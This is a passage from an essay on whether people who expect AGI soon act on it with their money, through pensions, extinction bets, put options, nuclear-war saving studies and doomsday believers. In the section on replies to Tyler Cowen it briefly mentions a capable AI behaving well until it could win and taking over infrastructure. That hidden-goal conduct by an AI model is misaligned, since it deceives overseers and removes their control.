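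Most of the 13 made modest changes or none. Only one reported leaving workplace pensions altogether. The person who now saves 30% to 50% of their income still saves several times as much as a typical American. AI was not always the only reason for a change. The former early-retirement enthusiast had also taken time off during the pandemic and found they didn't like being out of work.

These numbers can't show how common each choice is among people with short timelines, because the wording of each question affected who answered. People whose timelines had changed nothing had little to add to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, and nobody there reported saving exactly as before. The pension post gave people who disagreed a reason to reply, and one wrote only "Datapoint: I put money in my pension." Most commenters gave no income, age or forecast, so the comments don't show whether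 those with the shortest timelines made the biggest changes.

In *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) asked whether people who think AI may soon kill them live as though they believe it. None of the three people who replied reported a financial change. One recommended "99% business as usual" for several years, because they expected replacing most workers to take much longer than building the technology. Another, a university teacher in Sweden, said they would carry on as always with family and work, but noted that their parents owned four houses in a forest.

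Journalists have found people who went further. Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed AI researchers and other technology workers for a feature that Huxiu republished in Chinese in October 2026. Several had stopped saving for retirement and planned to spend what they had within a few years. Kokotajlo, whose timelines are among the shortest, told Price that he had less money each year than the year before. He may be spending it deliberately, but his departure from a well-paid job at OpenAI could also explain the decline.

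Another interviewee, who used the name Henry, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He was giving a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He also planned to build a shelter to give his family a chance of surviving engineered diseases, for less than $10,000 including three years' food. A company called Fonix sells ready-made shelters for $39,000. A survey limited to saving and ordinary spending would miss much of how Henry's forecast affects his finances.

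Price's interviewees are no more representative than the forum users. A reporter writing about people who are spending their retirement savings has to seek them out, and has little reason to write about someone who keeps paying into a 401(k). Fund managers such as Aschenbrenner attract even more attention, but they mostly invest other people's money.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

During the Cold War, many Americans thought they might die in a nuclear war before they could spend their savings. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether this made them save less. Economists already had equations for predicting private-sector saving. Slemrod added a measure of how threatening nuclear war seemed and checked whether it improved the predictions.

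One measure of the threat of nuclear war was the Doomsday Clock in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors move the hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. Another was how much the press wrote about nuclear war. In every test, private saving was lower when the threat was higher, and the effect was large and statistically significant.

Slemrod did not consider the results conclusive. The clock reflects the opinions of a few editors, who may have been more or less worried than the public. The editors had changed it only eleven times by 1984, so it could match changes in saving by chance, or because both follow something else, such as inflation. The press index is closer to what the public saw, but newspapers also write more about war when other things are going wrong.

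Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided some of these problems by using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all. They also tended to report less favorable changes in their saving and to plan to save less in the future. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The psychological adjustment matters because gloomy people might expect a war and also save little for reasons unrelated to that expectation.

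The same people answered questions about the danger and about their money, and nobody has yet collected this kind of evidence about AGI. But it may not prove that fear of dying reduced their saving. Fear of losing a job to AI ought to make people save more, yet Chapleau and colleagues found that people with this fear also expected to save less, even after similar adjustments. If people with money troubles tend to be more fearful in general, almost any fear will appear to reduce saving.

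A rough calculation suggests that the falling fear of war should have had only a small effect on national saving. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans in 1983, but only 29% in 1989, saw at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. The calculation assumes that everyone in this group put the chance at exactly 50% and thought a war would make their savings useless, while everyone else ignored the danger. In the two-period model used earlier for retirement saving, the fall in fear would increase total saving by about 9% with a gamma of 1 and 3% with a gamma of 3. A national saving rate of 10% would rise to between 10.3% and 10.9%.

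The American personal saving rate actually fell from about 10% to about 8% over those six years. That doesn't refute the theory, since rising share prices and easier credit also gave people reasons to save less. But it shows that ordinary economic changes can easily hide an effect of this size, and it makes the large effect in Slemrod's 1986 paper harder to believe.

Many people who feared nuclear war also failed to act on their fears. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed surveys and experiments and found major discrepancies between what ordinary people believed about nuclear war and what they felt and did. The review considered political activity and preparations for survival, which take more deliberate effort than spending a little more each month. Fear might therefore have reduced saving even among people who never joined a protest or built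 a shelter.

Nuclear war is most like the extinction outcome. Few people expected it to make everyone rich, or to take their job while leaving rich people's investments intact. The Cold War studies therefore give modest support to the idea that fear of extinction leads people to save less. They can't show what people do when they fear both extinction and unemployment, as many people with short timelines do.

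### How to get better evidence

In June 2023, about 70 people attended an event on AI governance that the pension post's author organized in London. On arrival, they placed notes on a wall chart to show when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest group put the chance at about 25%, with AGI around 20 years away. The next largest put it at about 75%, with AGI around seven years away. The guests did not record what share of their pay went into a pension, so the two groups' pension saving can't be compared.

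Seventy people would still have been too few to detect anything but a very large difference. If 80% of workers with long timelines paid into a pension and 70% of those with short timelines did, a survey would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If one worker in ten has a short timeline, a random sample would need about 2,900 workers to include 290 with short timelines. Researchers could do this more cheaply by also recruiting at AI companies and conferences, as long as they compared people with similar jobs and pay.

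Payroll records would be better evidence than people's own reports of what they save, because they would show whether someone who says retirement planning is pointless still takes the employer match. But researchers would also need to ask about other accounts, debts and investments. Otherwise, they would mistake someone who moved money from a 401(k) to an index fund for someone who had stopped saving.

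Following the same people over time would help to separate the effect of timelines from differences in temperament and income. The organizers of the panel that Chapleau and colleagues used already interview its members more than once, so they could add questions about AGI and see whether people who come to expect it sooner then change how much they save. To test more directly whether timelines affect saving, researchers could show a summary of recent AGI forecasts to a random half of a company's workers, then compare both halves' pension contributions six months later. With random assignment, money troubles couldn't explain a difference between the halves.

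A study of how short timelines affect saving would have to ask what people expect AGI to do as well as when they expect it. Suppose half of those with short timelines fear extinction and cut their saving from 10% of income to 5%, while the other half fear losing their jobs and raise it to 15%. The average would stay at 10%, and a researcher who had asked only when people expect AGI would wrongly conclude that short timelines make no difference to saving.

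## Bets and put options as tests of belief

A few people have bet money directly on their forecasts of what AI will do. An ordinary bet doesn't work for someone who expects extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, solves this by paying the pessimist first. The pessimist can use the money until an agreed date and, if the world survives to that date, pays back more than they received.

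### Three bets on extinction

The best-known bet of this kind dates from January 2017, when Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world counts as not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan had won every public bet he had made, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit that record to keep the world from ending.

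For nine years nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan. Then Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, took $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

Colbourn had already made a much larger bet. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or an organization of his choice €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million and wanted to raise more money for animal welfare.

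Each bet is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. In all three, the borrower repays twice the sum borrowed, so the real interest rate depends only on the length of the loan. For a 13-year loan, the rate is 2^(1/13) − 1, or 5.5% a year. The last column of the table gives the chance of extinction at which a risk-neutral borrower who discounts the future at 3% a year breaks even.

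| Bet | Paid now | Owed if the world survives | Time | Interest above inflation | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 27% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 44% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% | About 44% |

Yudkowsky got by far the best terms. Caplan sees the 2017 bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. He might have done better with shares, as the S&P 500 has more than tripled since January 2017 and more than doubled after inflation. If Yudkowsky had put the $100 into an index fund, he could already repay Caplan and keep the difference.

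Colbourn's terms are closer to those of a credit card. He told forum users that he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, only just above the break-even figure. One user calculated that he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency charged about 10% interest, with no guarantee that the rate wouldn't rise.

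### Why setting the money aside removes the gain

The believer gains from such a bet only by using the money before the end, so the lender has to worry that the believer may not have enough left to repay. Locking up the repayment in advance would protect the lender, but it would also remove the believer's reason to make the bet.

Suppose a believer has €20,000 in savings and wants to give €10,000 to a campaign. They could give away half and keep the rest. If they instead take Grilo's €10,000 and put up their €20,000 as security, the campaign gets the same amount, but they lose the whole €20,000 if the world survives. If it ends, they are no better off than if they had used their own money. Yudkowsky made this objection when Colbourn proposed bets with collateral.

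Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he saw about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. He also expected his investments to more than double, which can make the bet worthwhile. If the locked-up €20,000 stays invested and triples in real terms, he has €40,000 left after repaying. If he had given away €10,000 and invested the other €10,000, he would have only €30,000. The bet leaves him with more money whenever the investments more than double, but in that case he is borrowing to invest, and could profit even if he put the chance of extinction at zero.

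A bet can also help someone whose wealth is hard to spend, such as a homeowner with no cash. One reader offered Colbourn up to $10,000 if he secured the debt against a building. Colbourn had heard secondhand from a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract.

### Default and small stakes

Without collateral, the lender has to trust the borrower. Grilo expected a global share fund to grow by 5% a year above inflation, which would have turned €10,000 into about €12,000 over the life of the bet. He therefore needed to recover at least 60% of the €20,000 to match the fund, and he expected to recover 90%. At the same rate of growth, Caplan needs to recover about 94% of what Yudkowsky owes him, because he waits much longer for his money to double.

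A sincere believer may be an especially risky borrower. If Colbourn still thinks in December 2027 that the end is near, he may want to spend the €20,000 on preventing it instead of paying Grilo. Grilo thought this unlikely, because he expected the world to look about as safe then as it did in 2024. Colbourn said that betraying other people's trust for short-term gain was the attitude that had caused the danger.

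Informal bets can also fail because people forget them, refuse to pay or die. A writer for the economics site Econlib won a bottle of wine by betting against a nuclear exchange, but forgot about the bet until the loser offered to pay. He told the loser that a surprising number of people had reneged on such bets, then noticed a clause canceling the debt if neither of them remembered it in time. Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet provides for death by passing Yudkowsky's debt to his heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

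Trust works best for small sums between people with public reputations, but a small bet is weak evidence of how strongly someone holds a belief. For someone who spends $50,000 a year, $100 is less than a day's spending. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could take Caplan's money for fun. Colbourn's €10,000 is substantial, but he said that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and that PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. A critic in the same discussion objected that when people make losing bets for publicity, it is harder to infer anyone's real odds from a bet.

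### The 2026 bet on explosive growth

A larger bet from August 2026 concerns economic growth instead of extinction. Under the signed terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side betting on fast growth wins if US output per person, which normally grows by about 2% a year, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time before the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Tom Cohen and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie staked $25,000 each. Against their $60,000, the economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

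The parties closed some loopholes. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the parties will still count only humans. They adjust the stakes for inflation, but nobody has put any money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side risks $1 to win $4. If the chance of fast growth is 20%, they break even on average, because their average win (0.2 × $4) and average loss (0.8 × $1) are both 80 cents. Anyone who cares only about average winnings should bet on fast growth if they think its chance is above 20%, and against it if they think the chance is lower.

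But the fast-growth side collects only if the economy has taken off, and a dollar may then be worth less to them. If a dollar in that world is worth v times as much to them as a dollar in the world where they lose, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 4v). The table assumes a gamma of 1 and a person who now spends $50,000 a year.

| The winner after fast growth | Value of a dollar | Break-even chance |
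|---|---|---|
| Lives as before | 1 | 20% |
| Spends twice as much | 0.5 | 33% |
| Spends twenty times as much | 0.05 | 83% |
| Has lost their job and spends $20,000 | 2.5 | 9% |

A person who thinks fast growth has a 30% chance could sensibly refuse this bet if they expect to share in the wealth, while a person who gives it 10% could accept for fear of losing their job. The same reasoning makes Moll and Ho willing to offer more generous odds, because they pay out only if the country has become much richer. If everyone expects to be twice as rich after a boom, the dividing line between accepting and refusing is a 33% chance of fast growth, not 20%.

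MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends less on how rich he would be by then. But the charity would get the money only after very fast growth had begun, perhaps too late to do much good.

Earlier bets on AI and growth run for longer. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett bet that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in a single year before 2043, with an alternative condition based on energy use. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky, who has written extensively about AI risk, wins $5,000 from him if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan is also the judge. Because this bet also pays after an economic disaster, Karnofsky could collect when he needs money most, provided that Caplan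 can still pay.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI should bet against the stock market. He first made the argument in October 2024 in *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, often worry about extinction from AI. Cowen wrote that he had never met one who understood finance as well as they understood other subjects.

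He listed ten replies that he considered plainly wrong, including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?", and left readers to work out why. In an addendum he recommended steadily buying put options with a small percentage of one's wealth. The puts would pay out if share prices fell once people recognized that disaster might be coming, so the buyer wouldn't have to wait for the disaster.

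Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He now specified that worriers should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are far *out of the money*, meaning that their fixed selling price is well below the current market price. Such puts are cheap because they pay out only after a severe crash. In 2024 he had said a real pessimist should use leverage, but he now said none was necessary.

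Puts were fairly cheap at the time. The VIX volatility index closed at 15.30 on August 11 (Kass, 2026, *Daily Diary*), below its long-run average of about 20.

### The replies

The science writer Tom Chivers replied that Cowen had missed the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen answered that a person can own shares and also buy a few puts, and that most bad scenarios pass through a stage of "great worry and catastrophe" in which the puts would pay.

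The first half of Cowen's answer is right, since a person with $500,000 in shares who spends $5,000 on puts keeps nearly all of the gain from a boom. The second half depends on how a disaster would unfold. Another critic said that by the time anyone started to worry about a takeover, AI would already control all infrastructure. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, Cowen points out that this critic is already worried. He argues that other people will notice the evidence too if it grows, and asks why the critic is so confident if it will never persuade anyone else.

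This is a good objection to someone who expects increasingly serious accidents, but it is less effective against someone who thinks a capable AI would behave well until it could win. Investors can already find that argument and have mostly ignored it, and if it is right, they will get no public warning that would change their minds. But anyone who holds this view also has to accept that little can happen to confirm it before it is too late.

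Public worry may not be enough to make the puts pay off, either. Cowen suggests that worriers dismiss harms such as $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs as too mundane. That sum is well under 1% of the value of American shares, so investors could take it fully into account without the market falling anywhere near 30%.

By Cowen's account, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that it is hard to know which shares to bet against and when. Cowen replied that if the danger threatens the whole economy, buyers can use puts on a broad index instead of picking shares. On timing, he said they don't need ten-year contracts and can keep buying shorter ones as evidence accumulates. That works, but spending $5,000 a year on premiums for ten years costs $50,000, or about $66,000 counting the 5% a year the money could have earned.

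Yglesias answered in September that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish advice, such as buying Nvidia. Some recommended far out-of-the-money call options on index funds. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this might kill everyone. The first belief matters more for investments, so the opposite of their view, for an investor, is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that their position looked so much like plain optimism.

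Cowen had already called long positions "easy bets", because shares usually earn a normal return even when the buyer's theory is wrong. That is true of an index fund, less true of Nvidia, and not true of far out-of-the-money calls, whose buyers lose everything they paid if no boom comes. People who buy these calls every year spend money on their beliefs just as buyers of puts do, but they are betting that AI will make companies much more valuable.

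*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reprints part of a post from the blog Model Thinking, gives a mathematical version of the case for owning shares. In its model, an investor divides money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares. A high chance of doom makes the investor care less about the future and changes how much they spend now, but not how they divide what they invest. The model assumes that the shares' average return and volatility stay the same over time. Cowen claims they won't, because a crash will come before the end, so the model doesn't refute him.

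### What $5,000 a year of puts would buy

Suppose an index stands at 100 and a one-year put gives the right to sell it at 70. With volatility of 30% and interest at 4%, the put costs about $1 under the standard pricing formula, so $5,000 buys 5,000 puts. If the index ends the year at 50, each put pays $20 and the holder receives $100,000. If it ends at 60, they receive $50,000, and at 70 or above they receive nothing. In 2008, when the S&P 500 fell by about 38%, $5,000 of puts bought on these terms at the start of the year would have paid about $42,000.

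The illustrative saver sees a 60% chance of AGI within ten years and stops buying puts when it arrives, paying about $36,500 in premiums on average. The next table assumes that the market halves in the year AGI arrives, whatever happens afterwards, and ignores ordinary crashes. It shows what the $100,000 is worth to the saver in dollars spent today, with a gamma of 1.

| Outcome | Chance within ten years | How the saver uses the $100,000 | Value to the saver | Value × chance |
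|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary so far | 40% | The puts pay nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 21% | Spends it in the last year of life | $55,000 | $11,600 |
| Shared abundance | 21% | Adds it to $1,000,000 of yearly spending | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Job loss | 18% | Adds $10,000 a year to $20,000 for ten years | $203,000 | $35,800 |

If a crash always comes first, the puts are worth $48,400 and cost $36,500, so buying them is better than spending the premiums. Nearly three quarters of that value comes from job loss. If the market crashed only before extinction, the puts would be worth just $11,600. The saver would almost break even if it crashed only with mass unemployment.

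The program makes most sense for someone who thinks AI will ruin both workers and the stock market, perhaps because people without wages stop buying what companies sell. If AI replaces workers while profits soar, the puts expire worthless just as the saver loses their income, and calls or AI shares would have been the right insurance. The puts never pay in either of Chivers's two cases, a boom and a sudden end.

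Even a much more pessimistic buyer may have little use for put options. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, always a year after a market crash, and no chance of losing their job. The puts cost about $38,800 but are worth only about $27,500 to them, because $100,000 is hard to enjoy in a single year. With three years to spend the money, they would nearly break even. A donor who could use the $100,000 to help stop the disaster might value it at the full amount, which would make the puts worth $50,000. Cowen's advice therefore suits pessimists who expect a clear warning and enough time to act on it.

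Cowen also argues that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has lost nothing, because the purchase did not reduce their spending. That holds only if they would otherwise have left the money unspent. A person who expects a sudden end could have spent the $5,000 on a holiday and enjoyed it whether or not the market fell beforehand.

The program would also lose money in a slow decline. If the market fell by 25% a year for three years, it would lose 58% of its value but never fall to the selling price of any of the one-year puts. A buyer who correctly predicted the collapse and held each put until it expired would lose $15,000.

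## What a forecaster's finances reveal about sincerity

A forecaster is sincere if they believe roughly the probability they state, rather than lying or repeating a figure they have never seriously believed. Few people who fear AI have made public bets or bought put options, so judging their sincerity usually means looking at more ordinary behavior, such as whether they pay into a pension.

To judge a forecaster's sincerity fairly, an observer should first work out what that particular person would do with their money if they believed the forecast. The observer needs this to compare how likely the person's actual behavior would be if they were sincere and if they were not. Critics often skip the first step and assume that anyone who expects AGI soon must stop saving.

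### What the forecast predicts

The blog post reprinted in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* lists four ways people worried about AI could supposedly prove they mean it: betting against the stock market, buying AI shares, spending more now, or stopping their pension contributions. The first two largely cancel out, and money spent now isn't available to buy shares, so a forecaster who does one of these things won't satisfy a critic who expected another. The same act can also fit opposite forecasts. Refusing to save for retirement, for example, fits both Soares's forecast and Musk's.

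The prediction is more precise when the observer knows the person's age, wealth, family and view of money after AGI. Musk has $924 billion, so he doesn't need to save for old age whatever he believes about AI. A parent who fears mass unemployment should probably save more than before. Some people would change little even if they were sure they had only ten years to live. The Swedish university teacher who replied to CyrilB felt there was "nothing more I must do before I die."

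Risk aversion can matter as much as the forecast. In the two-period model of retirement saving, someone who earns $100,000 a year and will get a state pension of $25,000 should save nothing if the chance that savings will matter is low enough. The threshold is 25% with a risk aversion (gamma) of 1, about 6% with a gamma of 2, and about 1.6% with a gamma of 3. So if two such people both put the chance at 20%, the one with a gamma of 1 should save nothing, while the one with a gamma of 2 should still save about $13,600 a year. An observer who saw only their bank statements might wrongly conclude that the second person didn't believe their own forecast.

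Contributing to a Roth account or to a plan with a generous employer match can be worthwhile even for someone who expects to withdraw the money within a few years, so neither shows that a person secretly expects to grow old.

### Updating on what the person did

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds of sincerity afterward = odds before × (chance of the behavior if sincere ÷ chance if insincere)

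Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is sincere, and that 60% of sincere forecasters and 90% of insincere ones keep paying into a pension. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the forecaster keeps paying, the odds of sincerity become 60 to 90, so the chance falls from 50% to 40%. The contributions are only weak evidence of insincerity, because most sincere forecasters would make them too.

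By the same figures, 40% of sincere forecasters and 10% of insincere ones stop saving, so learning that a forecaster has stopped should raise the chance that they are sincere to 80%. A critic who treats continued saving as evidence of insincerity has to accept stopping as evidence of sincerity. If they instead call people who keep saving hypocrites and people who stop publicity seekers, nothing a forecaster does with their savings could change the critic's mind.

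Observers can also count the same evidence several times. If the forecaster also buys life insurance and saves for a child's education, and each act is as strong a sign as the pension, three independent updates would lower the chance of sincerity to 23%. But if a cautious temperament explains all three acts, the second and third add almost no evidence.

### Which acts are more telling

An act is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to do it. Such an act is usually expensive and private, and has no other obvious motive. The figures in the table are again invented, and each calculation starts from a 50% chance of sincerity.

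| Behavior | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Chance of sincerity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays into a Roth account | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Buys AI shares | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Stops paying into a pension | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Buys puts on the whole market every year | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Quietly turns down a generous employer pension | 5% | 0.5% | 91% |

Daniel Ellsberg's refusal to join RAND's pension plan resembles the last row of the table, because he gave up a lot of money and gained no publicity at the time. The evidence of his sincerity isn't perfect, because many people in their twenties neglect pensions, and Ellsberg told the story decades later as a campaigner against nuclear weapons.

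Nielsen mentions a report that some AI researchers have taken up smoking to show they believe AI will cure cancer before they die of it. Smoking will harm their health if they are wrong, but people enjoy it and can quit. A gesture meant for colleagues to see is also much weaker evidence of sincerity than a choice nobody was supposed to notice.

The evidence of Soares's sincerity is mixed. He said on a podcast that he doesn't save, but he was arguing for his cause and listeners can't check the claim. He also gave up nothing by telling the host that, with an unlimited budget, he would buy the chip supply chain, as Gioino reports. His move from Google to a nonprofit in 2014 is better evidence, since he probably gave up a great deal of pay. But it shows only that he took the danger seriously twelve years ago, not that he now puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%.

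The last two rows of the table also show why the absence of a telling act may be weak evidence. If only 10% of sincere worriers buy puts, learning that one worrier has none lowers the chance that they are sincere only from 50% to 48%. Cowen, who has challenged worriers to buy puts, has a better argument when he writes on Marginal Revolution that few if any of them do. On the table's figures, the chance that none of 50 worriers had bought puts would be about 0.5% if they were all sincere, compared with 36% if they were all insincere.

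That would be strong evidence if the 10% were right, but that figure may be far too high. Puts are a poor purchase for many sincere people, including those who expect a boom or a sudden end. Cowen mentions the trader Victor Niederhoffer, who thought investors should never hold an overall bet against an asset, and says his own view is not so different. Adding a few puts to a holding of shares doesn't break that rule, but ordinary investors who have absorbed the general advice may never consider puts.

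### The followers of Harold Camping

The best direct test of a doomsday belief comes from religion. Harold Camping, a radio preacher, predicted that God would take believers to heaven in the rapture on May 21, 2011, and that the world would end on October 21 (Religioscope, *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs*, 2013).

Shortly before the May date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (*The economics of faith*, 2016) offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, when the date would have passed. They made the same offers to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't set a date.

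Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to even $500 later, while most of the Adventists were willing to wait for far smaller sums. A risk-neutral person who takes $5 over $500 must think there is less than a 1% chance that the later money will be of any use. Raising the payment made no noticeable difference, and the economists concluded that the beliefs were extreme and sincere. Cowen commented in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment.

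The followers' choice is much clearer evidence of sincerity than a pension. They had to make a new decision, so habit can't explain it, and the money was useful to anyone who expected to be alive in June. The comparison group helps rule out the possibility that religious people are simply impatient or doubt that researchers will pay.

The experiment is limited evidence because it involved only a few dozen people, and $500 is small next to a house or a career. A follower who privately doubted Camping might also have refused the money for fear that acting on the doubt would forfeit their place in heaven. The economists modeled faith on Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of heaven outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth. An AI forecaster has no comparable reason to avoid hedging.

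The same offer would reveal nothing about most people who fear AI. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, has only about a 0.5% chance of dying from it in the next four weeks, so they should still wait for the $500. The Adventists also chose to wait, since people can believe that the end is coming and still expect to be here next month.

A longer delay does not help much, because the test could hardly distinguish a person who fears AI from one who is impatient. If the later payment came after ten years, a person who discounts the future at 3% a year and has no fear of AI would want $6.72 instead of $5 now. If the same person saw a 50% chance of extinction before the payment, they would want $13.44. But a person with no fear of AI who discounts the future at 10% a year would want $12.97, which is nearly as much.

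SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the forecasts of AI "doomers" with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The comparison is fair for anyone who names a date and claims to be certain. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 99% has little reason to save for a child's college, and if they do save, an observer may reasonably ask why. But a person who puts the chance at 30% isn't claiming certainty, and we should expect only modest changes in their behavior.

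### Why sincere people may not act on a forecast

Habit is probably the most common reason that people who expect AGI soon keep paying into a pension. A worker whose employer deducts contributions from each paycheck has to act to stop them, and may never get around to it. A new decision, such as the pension choice a forecaster makes at a new job, is therefore better evidence of what they believe than ten years of automatic payments.

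Many people also share their money. If one spouse puts the chance of extinction at 60% and the other at 5%, a couple that splits the difference will plan for about 33%, and their finances will reflect neither spouse's view. Money that the forecaster controls alone would be better evidence of what they believe.

Weakness of will can explain why someone who fears losing their job never builds up a reserve, because saving is unpleasant. It doesn't explain well why someone who expects the world to end still gives up holidays to fill a pension, since weakness of will would push them toward the holidays. It also makes spending weaker evidence of sincerity, because a person who already wanted to spend may find a gloomy forecast convenient.

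Some forecasters doubt their own reasoning or defer to other experts. A researcher might say that their own arguments imply an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, but act on 35% because most experts disagree and clever arguments have misled people before. Both numbers can be sincere, but stating only the 80% is poor communication because listeners will usually take it as the researcher's final view. An observer can ask which figure the researcher would use to decide on a mortgage.

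Fiske's review of attitudes to nuclear war suggests that a belief can also be sincere without having much emotional force. Sohl-Dickstein's graduate student, who still planned to become a professor, may be another example. Such people might change their plans, or at least feel embarrassed, if somebody pointed out that their plans conflict with their forecast. Someone who never believed the forecast would have less reason to do either.

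Finally, a forecaster may have good reasons to keep their finances normal. Mowshowitz advises worried people to stay "financially intact" in case they later get a chance to influence events. Someone who wants to persuade a government minister that AI is dangerous won't help their case by spending their whole pension early.

### Whether inaction counts against the forecast itself

Cowen thinks inaction is evidence about AI as well as about the people who fear it. He suggests that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all." On this view they aren't lying, but their best judgment is reflected in their behavior rather than in the probability they state.

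A forecaster's sincerity matters to anyone who relies on their forecasts. Suppose an outsider's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but they give 30% weight to an expert who says 80%. Their combined estimate is 27.5%. If the expert's behavior suggests that the expert believes 20%, the combined estimate falls to 9.5%. The outsider treated the expert's confidence as evidence, so they should lower their estimate if that confidence turns out to be weaker than stated.

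A forecaster's finances matter little as evidence when outsiders can examine the forecaster's reasons. A measurement of how fast AI is improving is equally good evidence whether or not the person who made it has a pension. Intuitions are also not obviously a better guide than explicit forecasts, because they come from living through ordinary years, and by Todd's count nearly everyone has recently underestimated AI progress.

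Sincerity is also a poor guide to accuracy. Ellsberg was sincere and wrong, as were Camping's followers. A chief executive who predicts rapid progress just to raise the share price could still be right. Learning that a forecaster is sincere removes one reason to ignore them, but it doesn't show that their reasoning is good.

### People who dismiss AGI

People who dismiss AGI rarely have to defend their finances, because ordinary financial behavior fits the future they expect. Nearly everyone with a steady job contributes to a pension, so contributing is only weak evidence that someone who dismisses AGI is sincere, or that someone who worries about it is not.

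Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still reasonably own AI shares, since chipmakers can prosper without it. But someone who says the whole AI boom is a bubble should keep a smaller share of their portfolio in AI companies than an index fund does. If all their savings are in an S&P 500 fund, they have made a large bet on the companies they say are overpriced.

Someone who expects a bubble to burst also has fewer excuses for not betting on it than someone who expects extinction, because they will be alive after the crash and their money will still buy things. They can fairly say that puts are expensive and that they don't know when the crash will come, but then they should accept the same answer from worriers. If 30% of sincere bubble-callers and 5% of insincere ones bet against AI shares, learning that a bubble-caller has made no such bet lowers the chance that they are sincere from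 50% to 42%, a bigger drop than for a worrier without puts.

Skeptics can also have money at stake. LeCun runs a company developing an alternative to today's language models, so he benefits if investors think those models are limited. He has also committed his career to that opinion, which suggests that he holds it. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund likewise gave him a reason to promote the opposite view and suggested that he believed it. A large stake is both evidence of belief and a motive to exaggerate, so an observer who mentions only the first for one side and only the second for the other is judging them by different standards.

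### Executives who profit from the prediction

A chief executive with a fortune in AI stock gains when investors believe that AGI is near. Such an executive would predict it whether or not they believed it, so the prediction is almost no evidence of what they believe.

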